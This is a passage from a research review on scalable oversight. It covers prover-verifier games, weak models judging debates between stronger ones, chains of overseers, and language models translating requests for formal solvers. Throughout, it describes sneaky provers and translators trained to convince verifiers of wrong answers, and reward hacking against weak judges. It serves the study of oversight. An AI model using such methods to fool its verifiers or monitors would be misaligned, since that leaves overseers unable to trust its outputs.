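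Even if the failures are real, the limits on the verifier's size are imprecise. The lower limit could be anywhere from a ten-thousandth to a thousandth of the prover's size, and the upper limit anywhere from a sixtieth to the same size. The verifiers that worked were not equally robust. Separately trained sneaky provers could still fool a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size until the fourth round, but found no way to fool one a hundredth of its size after the initial round. The main tests with people covered only the prover trained against a verifier about a thousandth of its size.

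Other research supports the first explanation more than the second. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that wrote solutions with 15 that judged them, and found that judges missed more of the errors made by stronger writers. A strong writer can build a consistent argument on an early mistake, without the contradictions often found in a weak writer's solutions. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own solutions and only a little from checking those of related models. This fits the idea that similar models share blind spots, but the study suggests that strong reasoning models may also gain little because they already check their work while solving.

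*Hard2Verify* (2025) also provides evidence that judging takes less ability than solving. Models judged the individual steps of their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems, and they agreed with human annotators on a larger share of steps than they had got right. Approving every step would have made the two shares equal, so the models must have flagged more wrong steps than correct ones. This is encouraging for weak verifiers, but each model was judging work at its own level, which is a much easier test than judging across a thousandfold gap.

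### Leaving the solver alone

Kirchner and colleagues thought they might be overstating the legibility tax, because their prover had to find the answer and explain it clearly in the same text. They proposed letting one model reason freely and training another to turn its reasoning into a clear proof. They also worried that pressure on a model's reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions.

Strong models sometimes reason in a private shorthand. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra invented a compact algebraic notation for its notes while playing puzzle games. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found that asking open-weight models for output in formats such as JSON or LaTeX substantially worsened their reasoning. Both findings support having a separate model present the answers.

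Kim and Lee trained a solver only to produce correct answers and then froze it. A translator received each problem with the solver's solution and rewrote the solution for a verifier, which was trained to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. Like the prover in the earlier game, the translator had two roles. In the *faithful* role, it was rewarded for convincing the verifier while keeping the solver's final answer. In the *sneaky* role, it had to convince the verifier of a wrong answer, and the researchers gave it the right answer so that it could avoid that answer without solving the problem.

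This required a different definition of completeness from Kirchner and colleagues', under which the prover must be right every time. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the translator's text whenever the answer is correct, so a solver's mistakes don't count against the translator.

Their theorem covers a game where the verifier commits to a rule and the translator then gives its best response. The game is at equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier accepts all the translator's correct solutions, and the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any source. The proof assumes that a perfect verifier is available, so it shows that the rewards favour the right behaviour but not how weak a real verifier may be.

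The theorem also doesn't show that the translator acts as a check on the solver. When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator in theory gets more reward for making the wrong answer convincing, and the only safeguard is the verifier. Kim and Lee's training reward removed part of this incentive.

They tested the systems on 1,024 school arithmetic problems:

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
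| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| The same solver with the translator | 56.9% |
| Single model trained to solve and explain | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so adding the translator barely reduced accuracy. But its instructions included the solver's final answer and required it to end with that answer. It only had to copy a number, which is weak evidence that it understood the solution.

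One of Kim and Lee's examples shows how little this kind of faithfulness requires. People borrowed 42 books from a library yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many they borrowed in total. The solver calculated 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator gave the 42, the 126 and the answer 168, but left out the addition. The sneaky translator gave the same two numbers and the answer 126. To tell which is right, a reader has to notice that the question is about the total and do the missing addition. The wrong version may look more natural because its answer is the last number it calculated.

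The 35-point difference from the single model also can't all be attributed to the separate translator. That model had no chance to reason before writing its explanation, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may be another main cause of its low score. They also stopped its training after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one.

The solver and translator both started as the same 7-billion-parameter model, and this lack of a size gap is the experiment's most important limit as evidence of how weak a translator can be. Only the verifier was smaller, at 1.5 billion parameters, and a preliminary trial with a 0.5-billion-parameter verifier improved legibility only a little. Kim and Lee judged legibility from samples and did not test it with people. The solver also wrote in ordinary language about books and prices, which a translator can follow far more easily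 than the output of a human-blind solver.

### What a proof checker would take over

If the solver writes formal proofs, a proof checker can replace the verifier in deciding whether a proof establishes its formal statement. The checker is sound by design, apart from the software faults described in the first section, and needs no training against sneaky provers. Completeness then depends on whether the solver can find a proof. *Self-Proving Models* (Paradise, 2026) describes related methods for training a model on a verifier's verdicts. Because a proof checker has no learned weaknesses for a very strong solver to exploit, the failure at a ten-thousandfold gap is not a reason to limit the solver's strength when a proof checker gives the verdicts.

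This division also helps to keep the solver human-blind. A solver trained against a proof checker learns only what counts as a valid proof, whereas a prover trained to convince a language model learns something about what persuades readers, and people also found its helpful solutions easier to judge. With a separate translator, the risk is that the translator learns to deceive, since persuading the reader is now its task. Kim and Lee trained one model in both the faithful and the sneaky roles, so a translator trained this way has practised deceiving its reader. Developers could instead use a separate model for the sneaky role, as Kirchner and colleagues did when they tested their verifiers.

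The checker still can't catch a misstatement. In an example from OpenAI, Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. A sneaky prover calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and the father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are right, so a program that checked only the arithmetic would accept them. The mistake is in turning the words into equations, which is the translator's job.

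The verifier in the game could learn to catch this mistake because its training data included the right answers. For something like a request for a fair rota, people would first have to supply those answers.

The translator's other remaining job is to explain the result. On the ward with six nurses, no rota exists because there are too few nurses to cover the nights. Suppose the translator correctly reports that no rota exists but attributes this to the rule against working a morning after a night. This would be faithful by Kim and Lee's measure, since the final answer is the same. The manager might then drop the rule and still have no rota.

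A program could catch this error by deleting the rule that the translator gave as the cause and running the solver again. The solver would again prove that no rota exists, which would show that the explanation was wrong or incomplete. Nobody would need to understand either proof, and the test would work however strong the solver was. But it would work only for explanations that attribute a result to particular conditions. To explain why a theorem is true, the translator would still have to follow the main idea of the proof.

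Researchers could extend Kim and Lee's experiment to measure this ability. They could keep the solver fixed, use smaller and smaller translators, and have people judge whether each explanation includes the steps that lead to the answer. The translator size at which explanations began to omit those steps would be a direct estimate of how weak a translator can be for that kind of problem.

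## How oversight changes as the gap widens

Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers worked only within a certain range of sizes. A similar pattern appears in debates between language models when a weaker model is the judge. Most studies of these debates use models without further training and change only which model judges, so they measure fairly directly what is lost by using a weaker judge.

### Weak judges and strong debaters

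*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways for a judge to choose between two answers. The judge could answer directly, or after a consultancy or debate of the kind that Michael and colleagues tested with people. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the consultant and the debaters. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, the weaker Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-3.5, and the still weaker Gemma 7B.

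On three of the nine datasets, the gap was in information, because only the debaters could read the article. Debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, which did no better than when it answered without the article. But all four judges, even the weakest, did best when they read the article themselves and answered without a debate.

On five datasets, the judge and debaters saw the same questions, on subjects such as arithmetic, logic and graduate-level science, so any gap between them was in ability. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, were both less accurate after a debate than when they answered alone. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. Debate apparently doesn't help judges that are too weak to follow the arguments or strong enough not to need them, and the benefit was small for judges in between.

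Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the stronger model defended the answer it would have chosen itself, which was right on 84% of these questions. A judge who heard only that model tended to accept its answer whether or not it was right. When an opponent also took part, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

### Why the size of the gap predicts so little

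Experiments with newer models help explain these mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had a strong model solve a programming problem or a logic puzzle and defend its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, then said whether the solution was right, and a weaker model, the judge, decided. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The gap is the difference between the share of problems the strong model could solve alone and the share the judge could.

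| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gap | Judge's gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 50 points | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 32 points | 15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 13 points | None |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 9 points | None |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 9 points | 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on the prompt |

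The last two pairs have the same gap but different results. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of repeating them. The gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, oversight should work better on formal problems, because a proof checker checks every step of every proof.

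A judge that does no checking contributes very little. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested weak judges on expert-level questions where two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. The judges found the right answer 19.6% of the time alone and 49.2% after a debate. Picking one of the two models' answers at random would have worked about as well as the debate, although results in individual tests ranged from 33% to 69%.

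Accuracy rose to 62.1% when the two models looked for the source of their disagreement and could change their answers. This gain is weak evidence of better oversight because the models effectively made the decision. They ended up agreeing at least 96% of the time, and one of the judges accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Always siding with the more accurate model would have scored 64.6%. The cooperative format helped the weakest judges most, while stronger judges did about three points better with debate. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the two models are honest, although an overseer may need to find out whether they are.

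Most of these figures come from model judges, which may be poor substitutes for people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known technologies. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance.

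### When the stronger model trains against the judge

The stronger models in these studies could not learn from the judge's verdicts. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) removed this limit by training a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the model also trained as a critic of its own solutions, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

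The researchers also weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict, rather than using a smaller model. Its verdicts then got worse faster, but letting the model reply to the critic nearly made up for this. The critic needed a word limit because without one it won almost every time by writing at length.

Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when a program compared the final answers with known ones. For a solver that learns from a proof checker, the checker serves the same purpose as that program, so debate would matter mainly for questions that no program can answer, such as whether a formal statement matches a request.

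### A rating for each side

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to express the effect of the gap as a formula. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a more capable system, and gave each model one Elo rating for playing the overseer and another for playing the system being overseen. They compared these ratings with a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' replies.

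"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" predicts that a model's task rating depends on its general ability in three stages. A model below some minimum cannot play the game, so its rating stays on a low plateau. Above the minimum, the rating rises in a straight line. It levels off again when there is nothing left to learn.

Engels and colleagues tested this with a counting game in which two players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because 21 is within reach whatever the opponent adds. The same reasoning makes 11, 6 and 1 winning totals. Models wrote programs to play the game, and once a program used this strategy, greater general ability gave no further advantage.

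A sound proof checker is on the upper plateau because no solver, however capable, can make it accept a false theorem. The translator's judgement of whether a formal statement matches a request is probably on the slope, where more ability still helps.

In debate, the judge oversees the debaters. On questions about common misconceptions, the judge's task rating rose with general ability while the debaters' ratings stayed flat, presumably because a more persuasive debater also faces a more persuasive opponent. Two other datasets gave similar results, and on a fourth both ratings were mostly flat. If the debaters' ratings really are flat, the judge's success depends on its own ability and not on the gap.

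This is encouraging only if the judge is good enough to begin with. Engels and colleagues estimate that at a gap of 400 points in general rating, oversight by debate succeeds 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge who guesses. Their estimates for the other games, where random play almost never succeeds, were 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. All four estimates are for the best number of intermediate overseers. They are also extrapolations, because the general ratings of the models tested spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377.

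### A chain of overseers

Intermediate overseers could divide a wide gap into narrower ones, much as bootstrapping did in Burns and colleagues' chess experiment. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which, once trusted, checks the next, and the chain works only if every check succeeds.

Suppose the final system's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's, but the task gap is zero, meaning their task ratings are equal. Suppose also that both lines have a slope of 1, so each extra point of general rating adds one point to the task rating in either role. These assumptions favour oversight. When the two models have equal general ability, the overseer has a 400-point advantage in task rating and wins 91% of the time.

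With n equal steps, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is

P(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^((400/n − 400)/400))]^n

- With one step, the two task ratings are equal, so the chance is 50%.
- With two steps, each overseer has a 200-point advantage and succeeds 76% of the time. Both succeed in 0.76 × 0.76 = 58% of cases.
- With three steps, each overseer has a 267-point advantage and succeeds 82% of the time, but all three succeed in only 56% of cases.

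Smaller steps make each check easier, but every extra step is another chance to fail. The balance depends on how well an overseer does against a system no more capable than itself. The next table applies the same formula to three values of that success rate, with the general gap still at 400 points:

| Number of steps | Overseer beats an equal 99% of the time | 91% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
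| 2 | 94% | 58% | 6% |
| 3 | 94% | 56% | 3% |
| 5 | 92% | 48% | 1% |

Engels and colleagues prove that when an overseer has no advantage over an equally capable system, a single step of oversight always works better than a chain of steps.

Developers might build a chain of translators this way, with people checking a weak translator, which would check a stronger one, and so on until the last could follow most of the solver's proofs. The calculation suggests that one or two intermediate translators could help, but only if spotting a bad translation is much easier than producing one that escapes notice. Nobody has measured whether it is. Even if it is, the best chain in the middle column fails 42% of the time. The last translator would also have both great ability and a detailed model of people, a combination the proposal tries to avoid.

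Multiplying the chances assumes that the steps fail independently. If the two checks in the 58% example always failed together, the chain would succeed 76% of the time, and if they never failed together, 52%. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other in ways that make errors better or worse. Shared blind spots, such as the forgotten weekends, are a more serious problem for translators because they could lower the success rate of each check.

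### Chess engines built for weaker partners

A stronger system can also adapt to a weaker one to help it. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) studied this with Leela, a superhuman chess engine that learned entirely by playing against itself. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), players have described Leela's style as "alien" because it had no exposure to human games. That makes Leela a good stand-in for a human-blind solver.

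Each team paired a strong engine with Maia, a program that imitates human players rated about 1100. In one format, a coin toss before every move decided which partner would play it, and the partners could not consult. In the other, the strong engine named a type of piece and Maia chose a move for a piece of that type. The researchers built three engines to work with Maia and played their teams against a team made up of the strong engine Leela and Maia.

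The adapted engines' teams scored between 55% and 66.5%, though none of these engines scored more than 14% playing alone against Leela. The strongest player is therefore not necessarily the best partner. Strength still mattered a lot, since a team of two Maias scored only 7.5% in the coin-toss format.

The highest-scoring engine used models of the other three players to look two moves ahead. Much of its advantage came from leading the opposing Maia into mistakes. A version that did only this scored 62.5%, while one that only tried to make its partner's next move easier scored 57%. The 57% figure is more relevant to a translator, which has no opposing team.

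The adaptation was also quite specific to Maia's style. When the researchers replaced Maia with a weakened Stockfish, another engine, that played at the same level but in a different style, the highest-scoring engine's result fell to 44%. It did better with imitations of 23 individual human players, with a median score of 53.3%, even though it modeled them only as a generic Maia of similar rating.

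People who study with chess engines have a related problem. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) reports that the move sequences engines recommend are often too hard for most players to follow. The right help also depends on the player. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), a weak enemy king was strongly associated with advice to less skilled players but not to highly skilled ones, who perhaps already knew how to finish the attack. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) presents a benchmark that pairs a language model with a chess engine and includes tasks such as having the language model explain why a position favours one side.

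A solver could also adapt to its translator, but it would have to learn what is easy for the translator. Because the translator learned from human text, the solver would then learn something about people. A weaker solver that is also human-blind might be a safer training partner. Developers could interrupt the strong solver at random points and reward it when the weaker one can finish the proof, much as in tandem training. This should make the strong solver's proofs proceed in smaller steps. But the result with Stockfish suggests that proofs suited to a weak solver may still be hard for a language model to follow.

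### An opponent that does not know its overseer

In Engels and colleagues' games, the stronger system knows a lot about its overseer. Debaters, for example, share a language with the judge and have read many arguments that people found convincing. A human-blind solver knows none of this, so it is probably less dangerous at the same gap than the overseers' low success rates in the deception games suggest. Those rates are more relevant to people checking a translator, which does know what people find convincing.

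Hamade and colleagues' games provide some evidence that knowledge of the weaker player matters separately from strength. After each engine moved, the researchers measured how much Maia's next move reduced its chance of winning. In positions that Leela's team had faced, Maia lost an average of 4.5 percentage points after a move by the highest-scoring adapted engine and 3.3 after a move by Leela. Leela was much stronger, but the adapted engine had a model of Maia. For the other two adapted engines, the effect was smaller and depended on how it was measured.

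This comparison is limited evidence about a solver that tries to mislead. Leela learned by playing against an equally strong opponent, so its training did not reward traps that only a weak player would fall into. One of the adapted engines was a copy of Leela trained further on 10,000 games that included Maia's moves. A solver might likewise learn its translator's weaknesses from a record of which results the translator accepted. Developers who want to prevent this should train the solver on the proof checker's verdicts, not the translator's.

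## Tests of language models as translators for formal solvers

Engineers already use language models to translate problems for formal solvers, which are conventional software. Tests of these pairs are the most direct evidence available on the proposal. The solvers are as human-blind as possible, because programmers wrote their search procedures by hand, with nothing learned from data. They are also narrow, so these pairs resemble the proposal more in their division of labour than in the power of the solver.

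### From a sentence to a robot's route

Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, give a robot the instruction "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2". The target language is *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators about time to ordinary logic: F for "at some point", G for "at every point" and U for "until". With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", a correct translation is

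F street_5 ∧ G ¬parking_lot_2

Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, built a pipeline that turns instructions of this kind into a controller, the program that steers the robot:

1. A language model writes the formula.
2. Fixed grammatical rules turn the formula back into stilted but exact English, which the user accepts or rejects.
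3. A program called Spot converts the formula into an automaton that tracks the robot's progress. Here it would record whether the robot has reached street 5 and whether it has entered the parking lot.
4. A solver combines the automaton with a map of the robot's possible moves and searches for a controller that always satisfies the formula.

A plausible misstatement of the same instruction is

¬parking_lot_2 U street_5

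This formula keeps the robot out of the parking lot only until it reaches street 5. Every route that obeys the correct formula also obeys this one, so a few test drives might not reveal the error, and the solver would find a controller as easily as before. The word "until" in step 2 would be the user's only warning.

Claude Opus 4.7, the best performer in the study's main test, correctly translated 48.4% of the instructions for a simulated robot. When a translation was correct and of a type the solver supports, the solver produced a controller 97.3% of the time, and every controller satisfied the formula. For supported formulas, translation therefore failed far more often than the solver did. Bayat and colleagues have not yet measured how often users catch a wrong formula in step 2. *claimcheck* (2026) automates that step with two models. The first translates the formal statement into English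 without access to the request, so it cannot simply repeat it, and the second compares that translation with the request.

### Small translators against large ones

Schön and colleagues compared translators of very different sizes on three tasks: errands for a robot, sentences with logical structures absent from the training data, and commands for a rover in a mine. Their own translator has about 0.4 billion parameters. Instead of generating text, it answers preset questions, such as whether the instruction names a place to avoid and which place. A fixed rule then assembles the formula from the answers. They also *fine-tuned* small language models, which means training them further, on examples of each task.

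| Translator | Parameters | Errands | New structures | Mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answering translator | 0.4 billion | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 1.5 billion | 80.1% | 52.2% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 3 billion | 77.3% | 47.4% | 79.7% |
| Best of 20 small models without fine-tuning | up to 9 billion | 57.5% | 38.0% | 33.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | large general model | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
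| Claude Opus 5.5 | large general model | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |

In the mine rover test, a translator that runs on a Raspberry Pi hobby computer came within two points of Claude Opus 5.5. The rover's world has only 36 named conditions and eleven kinds of command, so specialised training can cover all of it. Both large models and every translator with specialised training did worse on unfamiliar sentence structures, where the question-answering translator scored almost eight points below Claude Opus 5.5.

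Some of the small translator's skill came from a large model. For the task with new structures, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 7,488 of the training sentences. The small translator scored 44.1% when trained only on the 4,680 sentences that came with the benchmark, and 66.3% after the researchers added Claude's sentences and another 16,000 that a program had generated. This suits the proposal, because developers could use a powerful model to prepare the training data and then keep that model away from the solver. Specialisation also limits the range of requests a translator can handle. The question-answering translator always produces a well-formed formula, so it would misstate a request that its questions don't cover instead of returning an error message.

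Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, found a similar result for a logic that describes what a group of agents can achieve regardless of what the others do. Two experts wrote 1,100 examples by hand. Fine-tuned models of 3 to 7 billion parameters reached 84% accuracy, against 86% for the best large model with a few examples in its prompt. The researchers used Llama-3.3-70B to mark the translations because it agreed with human experts most often. A more capable model was not automatically a better check on a translator. The strongest proprietary models were the worst markers because they rejected faithful translations whose wording differed from the reference.

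Developers can also help a small model without training it. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, gave four models three kinds of help: software that blocks any symbol the grammar forbids, solved examples similar to the request, and error messages from a parser, the program that reads the formula. The test had 70 requirements, and the last column shows each model's best combination:

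| Model | Parameters | Correct without help | Correct with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 68.5% | 78.6% |
| Mistral Nemo | 12 billion | 31.4% | 67.1% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 7.1% | 40.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 4 billion | 24.2% | 64.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the examples. With grammar rules and no examples, 97.1% of Qwen2.5's formulas were well formed but only 50.0% were correct, fewer than without any help. On 36 harder sentences, the same model scored 75.0%, which fell to 50.0% when the researchers removed stored examples with the same structure as a test sentence. Much of the gain on hard sentences therefore came from stored examples that nearly matched the test sentence.

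Results for *first-order logic*, which can express statements about all objects or about some object, show the same dependence on the material. Thatikonda, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models of 3 to 4 billion parameters to translate a set of premises and a conclusion for Prover9, an automated theorem prover. The solver's work then shows whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain. In their improved method, the model first lists the properties and relations it will need and then writes the formulas. For Qwen3-4B, the results were:

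| Test | Ran, before fine-tuning | Right answer, before | Ran, after fine-tuning | Right answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 42.7% | 35.5% | 96.5% | 94.2% |
| FOLIO | 6.4% | 3.5% | 58.1% | 38.4% |
| ProntoQA | 2.8% | 1.2% | 80.6% | 64.4% |
| ProverQA | 0% | 0% | 70.4% | 43.0% |

The model had trained on examples from the first two tests only. ProofWriter consists of simple artificial sentences such as "all cold people are red", while FOLIO consists of sentences that experts wrote about the real world. *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs* (Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi, 2024) had earlier paired GPT-4o with Prover9 and reported 95.7% on one version of ProofWriter and 66.5% on FOLIO. The best small models in the later study scored 97.8% and 40.9%. The comparison is rough because the test questions were not identical, but a small translator evidently can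 match a much larger one on narrow material and still be far behind on varied prose.

### Passing the checks and being right

A formula can pass automatic checks and still misstate the requirement it translates. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, measured how often this happens. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on requirements from thirteen fields, including aerospace and medical devices. Their software checks that a formula is well formed, that at least one sequence of events would satisfy it, and that at least one would violate it. Of the model's outputs, 86.2% passed all three checks, but only 27.8% had the same meaning as the reference formula, so about two thirds of the formulas that passed were wrong. With five examples in the prompt, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, matched the reference in only about 15% of cases.

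The misstatement about the parking lot would pass all three checks too. Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 wrong formulas that had passed, and 41 of them grouped the parts incorrectly, for instance "(p until q) implies r" in place of "p until (q implies r)". Another 28 confused similar operators, most often "until" with a weaker version that doesn't require the second event to happen. Under the weaker version, the robot could obey its instruction by never going to street 5. By the study's breakdown, the checks missed 71.6% of all errors, although its two overall rates imply about 81%. The checks were more useful in training, where rewarding the model for formulas that passed raised the share with the right meaning from 18.2% to 27.8%.

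A check can even give the right result on a wrong formula. Andresel and colleagues' system looks for requirements that contradict each other. They gave it three: every request must be granted, no request shall be granted, and some request will be made. The system correctly reported a contradiction, but the language model had translated the second requirement as "there are never any requests". An engineer who saw only the result would have no reason to suspect the translation.

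The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that language models often write more than 90% of formulas in valid syntax, but that no study has reduced semantic errors to below 10% in an open-ended domain. The mine rover results are consistent with this because that domain is closed.

Some of these errors are disagreements about ambiguous sentences. Andresel and colleagues' score of 50.0% on hard sentences rises to 63.9% if other plausible readings count as correct. Bayat and colleagues reviewed the sentences in their main test that no model had translated as expected. They rewrote 29% of all the paraphrases, which raised the average score by 9 to 11 points. If a person were available, a translator could ask which reading they meant. Thatikonda and colleagues' scores, however, may be too high, because there are only three possible answers and a wrong formula can still lead to the right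 one.

### Linking words to the actual setting

English, Walker and colleagues (2025) tested the steps of translation separately in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*. A translator has to pick out the phrases that describe events or actions, work out the logic between them, and link each phrase to a condition the robot or machine can recognise. In their warehouse setting, for example, "long chair" has to become "bench", and "glass for alcoholic beverage" has to become "wine_glass".

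Translating the logic was much easier than linking the phrases. When placeholders replaced the phrases, a fine-tuned T5-base, with only 0.2 billion parameters, translated every sentence correctly in all three of the study's settings. In the warehouse setting, the best model linked 34.4% of phrases correctly, and it got every phrase right in only 13.0% of sentences. The linking scores may be low partly because the models were small and are now old, the newest being GPT-4.1-mini, and because the test used unusual wording, such as "long chair" for a bench.

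English and colleagues report accuracies of 46% to 60% for the whole process with the best system, which are hard to reconcile with the 13.0% for linking. They almost exactly match the results of a more lenient test, in which a formula only had to accept one sample run and reject another, so they probably overstate how many formulas were right.

Newer models still translate sentences about real settings less accurately than sentences with placeholders. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly translated about 68% of Bayat and colleagues' sentences when they used placeholders, 20 percentage points more than when they were instructions to a robot among coloured regions.

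Linking depends on everyday knowledge that a solver with no information about humans lacks. Lam and colleagues give the example of a premise that people like Mark love barbecue. Any reader knows that Mark is a person, but the solver can't use this fact unless the translator writes it down.

### The gap or the translator's skill

The results of these tests suggest that a translator may only have to be good enough for its domain, in which case it could work with a solver of any strength. If the capability gap itself were the limit, the same translator would do worse with a stronger solver. Schön and colleagues' small translator was right on 95% of rover commands and 66% of sentences with new structures, and the difference came from the material it was translating.

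But most of these tests could not have detected an effect of the gap. Schön and colleagues, like Quansah and Bonnah, compare each formula with a reference formula, so the score doesn't depend on how powerful the solver is or whether there is one at all. When a study does run a solver, it almost always uses the same one throughout.

Lam and colleagues, a rare exception, paired four language models with three solvers, Prover9, Z3 and Pyke. On the version of ProofWriter mentioned above, GPT-4o scored 95.7% with Prover9 and 74.2% with Z3, while Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 62.5% with Prover9 and 91.0% with Z3. The two models did better with different solvers, which suggests that the solver's strength was not decisive. Each solver has its own input language, and GPT-4o's main trouble with Z3 was writing statements that would run. The study therefore mostly measured how well each model wrote each solver's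 language.

In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025), the solver did limit performance. GPT-4o wrote programs for logic puzzles in Python and in Prolog, a language with a built-in search procedure. The two did equally well on the smallest puzzles. On puzzles with four houses and six features per house, the Python programs solved 65% and the Prolog programs solved none, because Prolog ran out of memory. The solver was too weak for these puzzles, which is the opposite of the difficulty the proposal would face.

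There may also be little gap to measure, because translators often solve the problem themselves. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) studied 2,000 attempts by three models to write programs for tasks such as scheduling meetings. In 85% of cases, the model tried out possible answers in its reasoning before writing the program, and in 77% it reached a complete answer. Of the complete answers the researchers could check, 87% to 98% were right, depending on the model. In 47 cases, the program just printed the answer, so no solver did any of the work.

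Amonkar and colleagues then replaced the values in each problem, such as the times when people are free, with placeholders that only the finished program could fill in. This removed 97% of the solving without making the programs less accurate. A translator can therefore state a problem correctly without first solving it, which is encouraging for a pairing with a wide capability gap. But these models could have solved most of the problems themselves, and the understanding that enabled this may also have helped them write the programs.

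A stronger solver could still make results worse in ways that a translation score would miss. People would give it bigger problems, and Bayat and colleagues found that accuracy fell as formulas became larger and more deeply nested, even after accounting for sentence length. The same mistranslation could also do more damage. Suppose the robot has to return to its depot after visiting street 5, and the translator has written the "until" formula. A solver that stops at the first valid route may happen to avoid the parking lot, but one strong enough to find the shortest route will break the instruction by driving through the lot whenever that saves distance.

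None of these studies ran the test needed to separate the two explanations. Researchers would have to make the solver stronger while keeping the translator, the requests and the formal language the same, and count how often people got what they had asked for.

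## Misstated problems in formal mathematics and software verification

Mathematicians and programmers already use solvers far stronger than the conventional ones in those tests. The best documented is AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind built to write proofs in Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how a language model wrote nearly all of AlphaProof's training problems, and why the language model's many mistakes did little harm.

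### How AlphaProof got its training problems

AlphaProof combines a 3-billion-parameter neural network, which proposes the next steps of a proof, with a program that searches through the proposals. Lean checks each step. The design comes from AlphaZero, which mastered chess by playing against itself. Every chess game starts from the same position, but a prover needs many different theorems to work on, and people had written far too few of them in Lean.

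Hubert and colleagues therefore trained a translator, starting from the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro. Experts wrote Lean versions of about 2,500 problems and, for about 50 of them, explained how they arrived at the formal statement. Gemini wrote similar explanations for the rest. The translator then practised on problems that already had a trusted Lean version, while a low-powered AlphaProof tried to prove that each new statement was equivalent to the trusted one. Translations that passed became new training examples.

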